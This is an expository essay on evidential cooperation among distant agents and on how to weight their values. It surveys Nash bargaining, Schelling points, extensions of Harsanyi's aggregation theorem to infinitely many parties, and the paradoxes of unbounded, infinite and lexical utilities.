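Spohn proved a "folk theorem" for two players, which Treutlein generalizes to many players of uncertain types. Any definite plan that gives every type at least as much as selfish play is a dependency equilibrium. To see why, suppose each agent believes that the others will follow the plan if she does, and will act selfishly if she departs from it in any way. Departing then gives her no more than selfish play would, so she has no reason to depart.

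Alice and Bob can reach an equilibrium with utilities of 11 and 4, 10.5 and 4.24, or even 10.1 and 3.2, where they miss out on most of what they could have gained. The folk theorem rules out almost no outcome that both would accept, so it can't determine the weights.

The beliefs in the proof are also peculiar. Bob has to think that Alice would stop cooperating altogether if he gave slightly more than the plan required. If she reasons as he does, she seems more likely to give slightly more as well. A theory of which beliefs are reasonable might rule out many of these equilibria, but we don't have one. Treutlein lists as an open question whether anyone can rigorously justify the inference "if I choose the Nash solution, others probably will too".

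### Answers that stand out

Similar agents can achieve something even when nothing distinguishes one good plan from another. In Oesterheld's billion-dollar game, exactly five of 20 players have to ask for the prize. If each asks with probability *p*, the chance that exactly five do is

15,504 × *p*⁵(1 − *p*)¹⁵.

The chance of success is greatest, at about 20%, when *p* is 5/20, or 1/4. Each player then has about a 5% chance of a billion dollars. A small error in *p* makes little difference, since the players still succeed 17% of the time at *p* = 0.2 and 18% of the time at *p* = 0.3. But if they could choose five people together, they would always succeed.

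Suppose that each letter has a number from 1 to 20 on the back. Before turning over their letter, each player can resolve to ask only if their number is in a certain set of five. Exact copies could use any set, such as 3, 7, 8, 11 and 12, because they would all think of the same one. Players who are less alike need a set that stands out, such as 1 to 5. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such solutions, now called *Schelling points*. They can help even if they only reduce the number of candidate sets. If each player is equally likely to choose the first five numbers or the last five, the ten players with those numbers each ask with probability 1/2, and exactly five ask about 25% of the time.

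Many Schelling points on Earth are conventions, such as driving on the right. Distant parties share no conventions, and Oesterheld compares them to two strangers from unknown societies who meet in a narrow alley and have to guess which side to pass on. Other Schelling points come from small reasons that anyone can find. When someone wants a window open, the person sitting nearest usually opens it, although the difference in effort is trivial.

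Treutlein thinks simple axioms could provide such a reason for choosing the Nash solution. Several models of actual bargaining also lead to it. If two people take turns making offers, with a small risk that talks collapse after each refusal, their agreement approaches the Nash solution as that risk shrinks. The best-known alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain that party could have had. Treutlein finds its axioms more contrived when there are more than two parties. He also reports that Google Scholar searches return more than ten times as many papers for the Nash solution as for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but concedes that this may be because Nash is more famous and published first.

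Search results from one planet are poor evidence about what other civilizations have found. The simplicity of maximizing a product is better evidence, because many people looking for a rule are likely to think of a simple one. Even so, Oesterheld and Treutlein have discussed these questions with each other and still favour different rules. But in Alice and Bob's problem, the two rules give Bob nearly the same weight, so Alice and Bob would waste almost nothing if they used different rules.

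A larger difficulty is that agents who all adopt Nash's formula may still enter different numbers. The solution depends on what each agent could get alone, so an agent who is wrong about who controls what will use the wrong weights, even if she is right that the formula is the Schelling point.

### Rules of thumb

Ideally, Gloor thinks, cooperators would aim for equal gains, as Oesterheld proposes. He breaks this down roughly as follows:

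1. List the value systems of all cooperators, and rank the projects that would serve each one in every situation an agent might face.
2. Modify the projects wherever a change would make them better for several value systems taken together.
3. Add up the utility functions, with provisional weights that reflect how common and influential each value system is.
4. Predict what imperfectly rational agents would do if they tried to maximize this sum, and how much each value system would gain.
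5. Adjust the weights until all the gains are roughly equal, after variance normalization.

He tells his readers not to attempt this. In his practical version, a cooperator considers only value systems that people on Earth hold, and weights them by how many influential adherents take this kind of cooperation seriously. She then corrects for historical accident, perhaps with surveys of moral intuitions, since a view may be popular here only because of who promoted it first. She asks adherents what they would like her to do, avoids projects that work against each other, and looks for something she can do better than other cooperators on Earth. Occasionally she picks an unfamiliar view at random and studies what it would recommend.

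Gloor defends leaving out alien values on the grounds that each additional value system takes some attention away from the others, so including more of them doesn't automatically increase anyone's gains. If civilizations everywhere help the views they know best, they waste less effort on guesswork. This benefits an art-lover only if people in other civilizations also know about art-lovers, and someone whose values exist on a single planet would get no help from elsewhere.

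Oesterheld suggests simpler rules. One is to give up something mildly useful to you if it is very valuable to others. Another is to stop working on an issue if cooperators with similar resources would work against each other on it. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that charities for and against gun control agree to stop the part of their spending that cancels out and give that money to a cause they both support.

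Any such rule can secretly favour the person who adopts it, even if it looks unselfish. Gloor calls this superrationalizing and warns against it. Suppose adherents of a rare view worry that others will overlook them, so they take great care never to harm any minority and devote themselves to helping a view even rarer than their own. They may expect everyone else to be just as careful, but they are careful because their own values are at risk, and adherents of popular views don't have that reason.

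People can also deceive themselves when they choose at random. Someone might promise to study an obscure view if a die shows five sixes in a row, a 1 in 7,776 chance. If she would break her word when that happened, she can't treat the promise as evidence that others will study her own view. Oesterheld's test is whether cooperators with other values would plausibly have reached the same decision.

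### How much do mistakes cost?

Gloor thinks it is legitimate to doubt whether humans can get enough of this right to gain anything. He replies that people who sincerely look for an impartial rule should be as likely to overweight a value system as to underweight it, and that ordinary attempts to do good are also difficult.

Errors in the weights may balance out in this way, but nothing offsets effort spent on something nobody wants. Errors also don't balance out if everyone makes the same one. If agents everywhere overlook views that are hard to describe, those views always get too little weight.

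Cautious rules can work despite many mistakes if the first bit of help requires little sacrifice. Suppose two symmetric parties each have options that form a quarter circle, and both are sure to follow the same rule, but only some of the help they give does any good.

| How much of her own utility each gives up | What each gets if all help works | Share of help that must work for both to gain |
|---|---|---|
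| 2% | 1.18 | 10% |
| 10% | 1.34 | 23% |
| 29% (equal weights) | 1.41 | 41% |

Parties that give themselves double weight give up roughly 10%. This still brings most of the possible gain, and it is worthwhile even if three quarters of the help is wasted. The first sacrifices are so small because an agent who has done the best she can for her own values loses almost nothing by making a small change. The economist Robin Hanson calls this "marginal charity", and Treutlein uses it to explain where gains from trade come from.

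In some problems, even the first steps toward helping others require a larger sacrifice. If an agent can only choose between 1 unit for herself and 1.2 for someone else, more than 83% of the help has to work for helping to be worthwhile. Treutlein also points out that agents may have almost nothing to gain if the frontier bends sharply at the selfish option.

Weak correlation has the same effect as wasted help. If an agent's choice is half as strong evidence about agents with other values as about like-minded agents, and half of all help is wasted, she should count only a quarter of the help. On the quarter circle, equal weights would make her worse off, giving up 10% would barely benefit her, and even the best plan would gain her only about 3%. If the correlations are as lopsided as DiGiovanni suspects, she might have to count only a hundredth of the help. The best plan would then gain her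 about 0.005%, which probably wouldn't justify the effort of finding out what other agents want.

Since 2023, writers have focused more on how strong these correlations are and on help that would suit many value systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR) *Overview* (2017), since extended to 2025, lists essays by Finnveden on whether our choices resemble those of AIs and whether we could benefit distant AIs. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* recommends making any advanced AI systems we build cooperative towards other value systems. This would plausibly benefit many kinds of agents, so we could do it without first settling the weights. In the current version of the *Overview*, CLR adds that evidential cooperation is not one of its research priorities.

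## Infinitely many parties

In an infinite universe, distant agents who want to work out a shared objective may have infinitely many parties to include. Treutlein assumes a finite number of agents and acknowledges that this is a problem, because a universe large enough for evidential cooperation is most likely infinite. He thinks infinity plausibly won't change his conclusions. Much of Harsanyi's theorem still holds with infinitely many parties, but the weighted-sum result may not.

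### A linear rule that need not be a sum

Most of Coulhon and Mongin's short proof still works with infinitely many parties. Pareto indifference makes the evaluator's utility a linear function of the list of the parties' expected utilities, plus a constant.

Only the last step needs the number of parties to be finite. With finitely many parties, we can change the list of utilities one entry at a time and add up the effects, so a linear function of the list must be a weighted sum. This process never finishes if there are infinitely many parties, so the evaluator's responses to changes in each party's utility alone don't determine her response when everyone's utility changes at once.

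*Harsanyi's Utilitarianism Theorems* (Zhou 1997) proves the general result that the evaluator's utility function is a linear function of the parties' utilities if and only if she satisfies Pareto indifference, and a non-negative linear function if and only if she satisfies ex ante Pareto. Under further conditions, the linear function is an integral, which extends the weighted sum to a continuous range of parties.

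Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, give a version with simple conditions. There are finitely many outcomes, each person is a point *i* between 0 and 1, and people's utility functions vary continuously with *i*. There are also two lotteries such that everyone strictly prefers the same one. An evaluator who isn't indifferent between all lotteries then satisfies ex ante Pareto exactly when, apart from a constant,

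*U* = κ ∫ *u*ᵢ dλ(*i*),

where κ is a positive number and λ distributes a total weight of 1 over the people. As they point out, λ may have nothing to do with how common each kind of person is. Even if nearly everyone cares mainly about art, λ can give most of the weight to the few who care mainly about suffering.

*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) drops two more of Harsanyi's assumptions, completeness and continuity, but still requires the parties and the evaluator to satisfy independence. Since a party may now be unable to compare two options, her utilities can be lists of numbers instead of single numbers. Pareto indifference still implies a linear rule. Ex ante Pareto implies that the rule never responds negatively to a party's gain, and strong Pareto implies that it always responds positively.

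The rule is *finitely additive*: if we split the parties into two groups, the evaluator's utility is the sum of the two groups' contributions. A finite group's contribution is the sum of its members' contributions, but an infinite group's contribution may not be.

### Weights for an endless list

Suppose the parties are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and all their utilities lie between 0 and 1. An evaluator could give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These weights add up to 1 and are *countably additive*, which means that the weight of any group, even an infinite one, is the sum of its members' weights. Because every party's weight is positive, the evaluator satisfies strong Pareto.

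However, party 1 counts as much as all the later parties together, and 512 times as much as party 10. Other countably additive weights can be less lopsided, but they can't be equal, because infinitely many equal weights add up to infinity if they are positive and to zero if they are zero.

Economists have the same difficulty with future generations, and they usually give later ones less weight. Nakamura (2025), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, notes that discounting by 1% per period gives people 100 periods away about 37% of the weight of people now. Generations come in a natural order, but civilizations that never interact have no obvious party 1. If each civilization counted outwards from itself, they would all use different weights and waste some of the gains from cooperation.

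An evaluator could instead use long-run frequencies. The weight of a group is then the share of the first *N* parties who belong to it, in the limit as *N* grows. The even-numbered parties have a weight of 1/2, and no individual counts for more than any other. The evaluator's utility is the long-run average, or *Cesàro average*,

*U* = lim (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*_N)/*N*.

These weights are finitely additive but not countably additive, because each party has weight 0 and all of them together have weight 1. Nakamura and Pivato (2020, *A Characterization of Cesàro Average Utility*) each derive the long-run average from axioms, much as Harsanyi derived the weighted sum.

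The halving weights and the long-run average are related through the weights 1 − δ, (1 − δ)δ, (1 − δ)δ² and so on, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 1/2, these are the halving weights. As δ approaches 1, the weights become more nearly equal and each shrinks towards zero. The weighted sum then approaches the long-run average, if there is one.

An evaluator who treats individuals equally in this way violates strong Pareto. If party 7 gains 1 unit and nobody else is affected, the long-run average doesn't change, so she is indifferent. The same is true if a billion parties gain. She also ignores some infinite groups, such as parties 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Only 1,000 of the first million numbers are perfect squares, and their share keeps falling towards zero.

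The evaluator even violates weak Pareto. Suppose there are three outcomes: a painting, a poem and nothing. Every party values the painting at 1 and nothing at 0, and party *n* values the poem at 1/*n*. Everyone strictly prefers the poem to nothing, but the poem's average value falls towards zero as we count more parties, so the evaluator is indifferent between the poem and nothing. No sum with non-negative weights could represent her preferences, because a positive weight on any party would give the poem a positive value. Yet she satisfies ex ante Pareto. She also satisfies what Nakamura calls *uniform Pareto*, which requires her to prefer a change if everyone gains at least some fixed amount.

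Long-run frequencies also depend on the order of counting. If we alternate between squares and other numbers (1, 2, 4, 3, 9, 5, 16, 6 and so on), we still count everybody exactly once, but the squares now have a weight of 1/2.

In some cases the running average never converges. Suppose party 1 gets 0, the next party gains 1 and the one after loses 1, the next two gain 1 and the two after them lose 1, then four gain and four lose, and so on. The running average keeps rising to about 1/3 and returning to 0. Nakamura proves that we can extend the long-run average to such cases and keep it linear, but his axioms only put upper and lower bounds on its value.

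McCarthy and colleagues discuss a third possibility, giving every party the same *infinitesimal* weight, which is positive but smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. An evaluator with these weights satisfies strong Pareto but violates continuity, because she prefers any chance, however small, of benefiting half of the parties to the certainty of benefiting one party by the same amount. No real-valued utility function can represent her preferences.

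| | Halving weights | Long-run frequencies | Equal infinitesimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante Pareto | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak Pareto | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strong Pareto | Yes | No | Yes |
| Continuity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indifferent when two parties swap utilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indifferent to every rearrangement | No | No | No |

### Strong Pareto and rearrangements

No evaluator who satisfies strong Pareto could have a "yes" in the last row. Suppose there is a party for every integer.

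| Party | … | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility in outcome *x* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Utility in outcome *y* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Outcome *x* is better than *y* for party 1 and the same for everyone else, so strong Pareto requires the evaluator to prefer *x*. But we can turn *x* into *y* by giving each party the utility of the one before, so an evaluator who is indifferent to rearrangements must consider the two equally good. This conflict can't arise with finitely many parties, because rearranging their utilities never changes the total.

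Even if the evaluator need only be indifferent when finitely many parties trade places, her utility function cannot be linear and also satisfy strong Pareto. Under linearity, a gain of 1 must add the same amount *c* to her utility whichever party receives it, and strong Pareto requires *c* to be positive. If everyone gains 1, her utility must rise by more than 10*c*, more than 1,000*c*, and so on for every finite multiple of *c*, so the increase cannot be a real number.

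Giving up linearity doesn't help either. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) cites a proof by Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra that no numerical function meets both requirements if there are enough levels of well-being. Complete rankings that meet them do exist, but it is impossible to describe one explicitly. Distant parties would have little use for such a ranking, since they have to arrive at the same one independently.

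In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) weaken the Pareto condition instead. A numerical function can combine impartiality with weak Pareto, or with a variant they call "almost weak Pareto", if and only if the possible utility levels contain no subset ordered like the integers. When such a function exists, it can be indifferent to every rearrangement of the parties' utilities.

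An impartial compromise utility function can satisfy weak Pareto if, for example, each party has only ten utility levels. But any continuous range of utilities contains a subset that rules this out, such as …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …, and lotteries give each party a continuous range of expected utilities. So if every combination of expected utilities is possible, every impartial compromise utility function violates weak Pareto, as the long-run average does.

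Goodman and Lederman prefer a different notion of impartiality, *permutation invariance*. It says only that if we rearrange the parties in the same way in both outcomes, the ranking of the outcomes stays the same. This is compatible with strong Pareto, but then some outcomes can't be compared, as they show with an argument of Amanda Askell's. Consider three outcomes:

- In *odd*, every odd-numbered party gets 1 and the others get 0.
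- In *even*, every even-numbered party gets 1 and the others get 0.
- In *odd minus one*, party 1 also gets 0, but everything else is as in *odd*.

If we swap the odd-numbered parties with the even-numbered ones, *odd* becomes *even* and *even* becomes *odd*, so neither can be better than the other. A similar swap that leaves party 1 in place shows the same for *even* and *odd minus one*. Strong Pareto requires *odd* to be better than *odd minus one*. If *odd* and *even* were equally good, *even* would also have to be better than *odd minus one*, which we ruled out. So *odd* and *even* are incomparable.

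The paper then examines how much an evaluator can still compare. It adds a condition that follows from independence and a form of Pareto indifference, and considers outcomes with finitely many different utility levels. The most complete ranking that meets all the conditions adds up everyone's gains and losses, and compares two outcomes only if finitely many parties gain or finitely many lose.

This leaves Harsanyi's weights with very little role. Suppose infinitely many regions each have their own Alice and Bob, who can get utilities of 11 and 4 or of 10 and 4.47. Both results are efficient and better than having no compromise, so Alice and Bob need weights to choose between them. But switching from one result to the other in every region helps infinitely many parties and hurts infinitely many, so the ranking doesn't compare them. It wouldn't compare them even if every Bob gained a thousand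 units for each unit that an Alice lost.

### Gambles that affect finitely many people

McCarthy and colleagues consider a case in which the evaluator's utility can still be an ordinary sum. Infinitely many people might exist, but each gamble gives only finitely many of them any chance of existing. If the evaluator assigns a utility of zero to anyone who is certain not to exist, each gamble has finitely many non-zero terms, and finite additivity is enough to make the evaluator's utility their sum.

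This works for a government that doesn't know who will be born but is sure the population will be finite. It is less useful for evidential cooperation. An agent who creates a painting may affect only a few people's lives, but if infinitely many distant art-lovers want more art to exist anywhere, she changes the utility of infinitely many parties. Her decision is also evidence about what infinitely many similar agents do.

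### Grouping parties into types

Cooperators' concern for distant places also suggests a way to handle infinitely many parties. Two art-lovers in different galaxies who want as much art as possible anywhere rank all policies the same way, so they can share one utility function. If there are finitely many value systems of this kind, we can treat each one as a single party, however many adherents it has, and apply Harsanyi's original theorem. This assumes that each value system can assign ordinary numbers to an infinite universe, which is a separate difficulty. The method doesn't work for parties who care only about their own regions, because a policy could then help half of the parties with the same kind of values and harm the rest.

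The theorem doesn't require the weights to reflect how common each type is, but most proposals for choosing them make them do so. An agent deciding whether to cooperate also needs to know how likely others are to have each type, since in Treutlein's model this determines how much help she can expect. In an infinite universe, we can't define the share of agents who love art as the number of art-lovers divided by the number of agents, because both numbers are infinite.

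The natural solution is to count within a large region and let it grow. Pivato (2023), in *Population ethics in an infinite universe*, develops this idea in moral philosophy, where he argues for ranking infinite worlds by average utility. He starts from an arbitrary centre in space and time, counts the people within distance *r*, and takes the limit as *r* increases. He needs three conditions to make the choice of centre irrelevant:

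- Every life lies entirely within some finite distance of the centre.
- There are only finitely many lives within any given distance.
- The number of lives within distance *r* grows more slowly than exponentially.

The last condition ensures that the outermost layer contains only a small share of the lives counted. If lives are spread evenly over four-dimensional spacetime, their number grows in proportion to *r*⁴, so extending the radius from 1,000 to 1,001 adds only 0.4%. Moving the centre by one unit therefore changes the count only slightly. But if the number doubled with every unit of distance, the last unit would always contain half of everyone, and two agents with different centres could find different frequencies however far they counted.

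Observers moving at different speeds also disagree about distances in space and time. In *Cesàro average utilitarianism in relativistic spacetime*, Pivato (2023) defines averages that, under similar conditions, don't depend on the observer's position or velocity.

These conditions may fail in the universes that make distant cooperation seem possible. In standard models of eternal inflation, new regions multiply exponentially, and different ways of counting them give different frequencies. Cosmologists call this the measure problem and have not agreed on a solution. Even if population growth is slow enough, the frequency of a type might keep fluctuating as the region expands, like the running average that never settles. Pivato therefore applies his method only to worlds where the relevant frequencies exist.

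His averages stay the same under many rearrangements. In a numbered list, for instance, parties can trade places as long as the share of the first *N* who move beyond position *N* shrinks to zero as *N* grows. That allows everyone to move by up to a thousand places, but rules out the reordering that gave the squares a weight of 1/2. Goodman and Lederman, following the economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey, would object that people's locations shouldn't matter morally at all.

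This objection has less force against traders. An art-lover can use distance to estimate what kinds of agents exist without thinking that nearby agents matter more. But to arrive at the same weights, the parties still have to count in the same way, or at least in ways that give the same frequencies.

A value system could have infinitely many adherents and still have a frequency of zero, if they become ever rarer with distance, as square numbers do along the number line. If weights are proportional to frequency, the compromise benefits these adherents only by accident, so they have no reason to take part. Harsanyi's theorem permits the other parties to give them a positive weight anyway, but those parties would then use resources everywhere to serve adherents whose help, averaged over all agents, is worth nothing to them.

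### A continuum of values

Treutlein worries more about the number of value systems than about the number of agents. He thinks there is probably a continuum of agents with a continuum of values. Dividing them into finitely many groups might approximately recover his model, but he warns that the general case could lead to "qualitatively new problems". The infinite case can matter even in a finite society because, as McCarthy and colleagues mention, an evaluator who is unsure what someone wants may represent that person by infinitely many possible types.

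Whether grouping works depends on whether parties with similar value systems want similar things. Suppose party *s* values a unit of art at *s* and a unit of relief from suffering at 1 − *s*, where *s* ranges from 0 to 1. If we divide the parties by *s* into ten equal groups and treat each party as if it were at the middle of its group, we misstate its values by at most 0.05 per unit. If the weights are spread evenly over all the parties, an integral like Zhou's and the average over the ten groups both give art and relief a value of 1/2 each.

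Strong Pareto also holds here, although each party has a weight of zero. If a policy benefits party 0.3 and harms nobody, it must also benefit parties just above or below 0.3, because their utility functions are almost the same as party 0.3's. Together these parties have a positive weight, so the integral rises. Strong Pareto could fail for the evaluator who used long-run frequencies, because party 7's utility function didn't have to resemble anyone else's.

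Suppose instead that party *s* wants matter arranged in one exact pattern, also labelled *s*, and considers every other pattern worthless. Two parties with almost identical labels then have nothing in common, so grouping them and producing the pattern in the middle helps at most one of them. With weights spread evenly, producing a thousand different patterns for a thousand parties adds nothing to the integral, so the evaluator is indifferent between doing that and doing nothing. Trade also fails, because even if there are infinitely many agents, a numbered list of their patterns would leave out almost all the possible ones. An agent who picked a pattern at random in the hope of helping somebody would almost certainly make one that nobody wants.

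## Unbounded and infinite utilities

A weighted sum can fail even with only two parties. Suppose Clara wants as many paintings as possible and values each as much as the last, so her utility is the number of paintings. Omar wants peace in his region, and his utility is 0 under constant war and 1 under lasting peace. Clara's utility is finite in every outcome but *unbounded*, meaning it has no upper limit.

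### Outbidding everyone else

Let Omar's weight be 1 and Clara's be *w*. A decision can increase Omar's term in the sum by at most 1. Giving Clara a probability *p* of *N* extra paintings adds *wpN*, which exceeds any possible gain for Omar once *N* is greater than 1/(*wp*).

| Clara's weight | Probability of success | Paintings needed to outbid Omar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 1 in a thousand | 1 million |
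| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1 quadrillion |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a trillion | 1 trillion trillion |

No positive weight is small enough to prevent this. Range normalization doesn't help either, because Clara's utility range is infinite, and dividing by it would give her zero weight. If we instead used only the range of outcomes she might actually get, a single very unlikely outcome could determine her weight. If she could normally get up to 100 paintings, a one-in-a-billion chance of a quadrillion would reduce her weight in every ordinary decision by a factor of ten trillion.

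In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) imagines Satan offering a bet to Pascal, who adds up happy days without limit. Satan will toss a biased coin. Heads means a thousand googolplex happy planets, and tails means fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth, after which Satan repeats the offer. Even if Pascal and his descendants accept all 20 million offers, the chance of ever getting heads is one in a googolplex. Pascal accepts because the expected gain is a thousand happy planets, although the almost certain result is a billion years of misery. If Pascal were one party to a compromise, with a weight of one in a million, Satan could offset the small weight by promising a million times as many planets. Pascal would still accept if his utility had a finite limit that was high enough.

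Someone like Clara can still be an excellent trading partner. Suppose she and Omar control ten projects each, and every project can either produce one painting or add 0.05 to Omar's utility. Omar can also spend two of his projects on a one-in-a-million chance of a billion paintings, which Clara values as much as 1,000 paintings. Without a deal, Clara gets 10 paintings and Omar gets a utility of 0.5. If he takes the gamble and she gives him her ten projects, she gets the equivalent of 1,000 paintings and his utility rises to 0.9. This deal maximizes the weighted sum when Clara's weight is between 0.0001 and 0.05.

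But suppose all twenty projects could be long shots worth 1,000 paintings each. Any weight in that range would then give Clara everything. Omar can safely agree to a fixed weight only if he knows roughly what long shots will turn up, and Clara's values put no limit on how much a long shot could be worth.

### Gambles with infinite expectations

In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss *n*, Clara gets 2ⁿ paintings. Her expected utility is

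½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. If Clara has any positive weight, so is the weighted sum, whatever happens to Omar. An evaluator who compares only the totals is therefore indifferent between peace and war in his region. She is also indifferent to halving the chance that the gamble takes place. She could consider only the differences her decision makes, but that helps only if her decision doesn't affect the gamble.

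Suppose a third party, Dev, dislikes paintings as much as Clara likes them. The gamble is worth infinity to her and minus infinity to him, so the weighted sum of their expected utilities is undefined. We could instead add their weighted utilities within each outcome and then take the expectation. With equal weights, the total is always zero. But if Clara's weight is 1.01 and Dev's is 1, the expected total is infinite, and if hers is 0.99, it is minus infinity. If separate coins determine her gain and his loss, the expected total is undefined for any positive weights.

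Beliefs about the universe can have the same structure as these gambles, even though no casino could pay such prizes. In a discussion of Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), one commenter points out that an agent who gives some probability to every computable hypothesis will find such a gamble for any unbounded, computable utility function. A program can generate one by picking a target utility at random and searching for an outcome at least that good. Christiano thinks his own probability distribution over the number of happy people who exist has no finite expectation.

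### Axioms that conflict

Russell and Isaacs (2020) show in *Infinite Prospects* that we can't handle the St Petersburg gamble by giving it an infinite value and inventing better rules for calculating with infinity. The gamble is better than any finite prize, because it would be worth *n* even if it were stopped after *n* tosses. But it is certain to pay only a finite amount, so it is worse than any outcome that is better than every finite prize. So no outcome, even an imaginary one, is exactly as good as the gamble.

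They describe Lin, who values money as Clara values paintings and owns a St Petersburg ticket. A stranger offers her $100 and a ticket that depends on another coin in exchange for hers. Lin pays $50 to travel to the stranger's house. On the doorstep she learns that the other ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite amount, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done this whatever the other ticket had won, so she was certain to end up worse off than if she had stayed home. An evaluator who gave Lin any positive weight would make the same trip on her behalf, even if the $50 came from Omar.

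Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the *Countable Sure Thing Principle*. Given a question with finitely or infinitely many possible answers, each with positive probability, the principle requires us to prefer one option to another if it is at least as good given every answer and better given at least one. Lin prefers her own ticket given any result for the other one, but by the same reasoning she prefers the other ticket given any result for her own.

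The version for finitely many answers is a standard part of expected utility theory. Russell and Isaacs argue that the main reasons for accepting it, such as not paying to avoid information, apply equally to infinitely many answers, but they are uneasy about the conclusion. They quote the example of Methuselah, who would give up a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extra life were long enough. His preferences seem reasonable, but they lead to the same trouble as Lin's.

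Christiano derives a contradiction without assuming that preferences are complete or transitive. Under his *antisymmetry* condition, no two lotteries can each be better than the other. Under *dominance*, replacing every part of a lottery with something better improves the lottery. In one example, the prizes are worth 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and a lottery gives nothing with probability 1/2, the first prize with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/8, and so on.

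We can now replace "nothing" with a coin flip between nothing and the first prize, and replace each prize with a coin flip between nothing and the next prize. Every replacement is an improvement, since half of 3 is more than 1 and half of 9 is more than 3. But the new lottery still gives nothing with probability 1/2, the first prize with probability 1/4, and so on, exactly like the original, so the original lottery would have to be better than itself.

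The problem is worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose a lottery yields 1, −3, 9, −27, ... with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, .... These outcomes contribute 0.5, −0.75, 1.13, −1.69, ... to the expected value. If we pair the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair is bad. If we instead leave the first on its own and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, every part is good. So the lottery is both worse and better than nothing, unless a mixture of good parts can fail to be good.

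A compromise can have this second problem even if none of its parties does. Clara's utility has no upper limit but can't fall below zero. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering may have a utility with no lower limit, but it is highest when there is no suffering. The weighted sum of their utilities has no limit in either direction.

Several commenters would keep unbounded utilities and restrict the lotteries. *Utility need not be bounded* similarly revises Savage's axioms to allow only the better-behaved infinite gambles. Restricting the lotteries leaves enough for Harsanyi's theorem, which needs only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, but it doesn't help an agent whose actual beliefs give her options infinite expectations. Christiano also doubts that we can restrict the lotteries in the way we want. Even if each of a person's decisions had finitely many possible outcomes, she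 might face infinitely many different decisions, and then her parents' choices about how to raise her would have had infinitely many possible outcomes.

When there are infinitely many people, the trouble can arise even if nobody has much at stake. In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) divide people into two infinite teams. Each team contains groups of 2, 16, 512, 65,536 and so on, and each person can win at most one cake. In the first game, one coin picks a team, and a second coin is tossed until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on the first toss, everyone in that team's first group wins. If it comes on the second toss, everyone in the second group wins, and so on. In the second game, both teams can win, but their first groups win if the first heads comes on the second toss, their second groups if it comes on the third, and so on.

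| First heads on toss | Cakes in the first game | Cakes in the second game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 512 | 32 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,024 |

Each person has the same chance of a cake in both games (1/4 for the first groups, 1/8 for the second, and so on), so ex ante Pareto makes the games equally good. But the first game always produces more cakes, so statewise dominance makes it better. Hong and Russell prove that the principles conflict more generally, assuming that benefits to others could make up for any loss to finitely many people. An evaluator with halving weights (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) avoids the conflict because she rejects this assumption. Under her weights, cakes for any finite number of later parties can't make up for the loss of party 1's cake.

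### Values that outrank all others

Suppose Hana wants to prevent torture and also likes paintings, but would never accept any extra torture for more paintings. She picks whichever policy leads to less expected torture and considers paintings only to break an exact tie. Her preferences are *lexical*, meaning they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

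Lexical preferences violate continuity. In an example from Russell and Isaacs, Maggie prefers the aquarium to the park and the park to staying at home. She would give up a certain trip to the park for a gamble between the aquarium and home, however small the chance of the aquarium. No such gamble is exactly as good as the park, because every positive chance of the aquarium is better and a zero chance is worse. If home has utility 0 and the aquarium 1, the park's utility would have to be infinitesimal.

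One good can be infinitely better than another without being unboundedly good. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* gives the example of a long and happy life, which could be infinitely better than the alternatives and still be the best possible outcome. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, uses lists of bounded numbers, compared lexically, to represent preferences that satisfy the infinite version of independence. Hana can therefore avoid Lin's difficulties if there are limits to how much torture and how many paintings could be at stake. The lists can be infinitely long, but they must have a first entry. Someone could put today's happiness before tomorrow's, tomorrow's before the next day's, and so on forever, but she could not put each day's happiness before the previous day's forever, because no day would come first.

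Oesterheld sets lexical values aside, since his compromise adds up utilities that are single numbers. The linear rule that McCarthy and colleagues derive without continuity does cover them. Let *h*₁ be the amount of torture prevented, *h*₂ the number of paintings, and *o* Omar's utility. The rule turns these three numbers into a new list, which the evaluator also compares lexically. Hana's weight is now a matrix, because it has to specify how much each of her two entries adds to each entry of the new list. For example, all three of these rules satisfy strong Pareto:

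| The evaluator's list, for any positive *c* | What it implies |
|---|---|
| (*h*₁ + *co*, *h*₂) | Peace trades off against torture, but the slightest gain in peace outranks any number of paintings. |
| (*h*₁, *h*₂ + *co*) | Peace trades off against paintings, but the slightest reduction in torture outranks any amount of peace. |
| (*o*, *h*₁, *h*₂) | The slightest gain in peace outranks any reduction in torture. |

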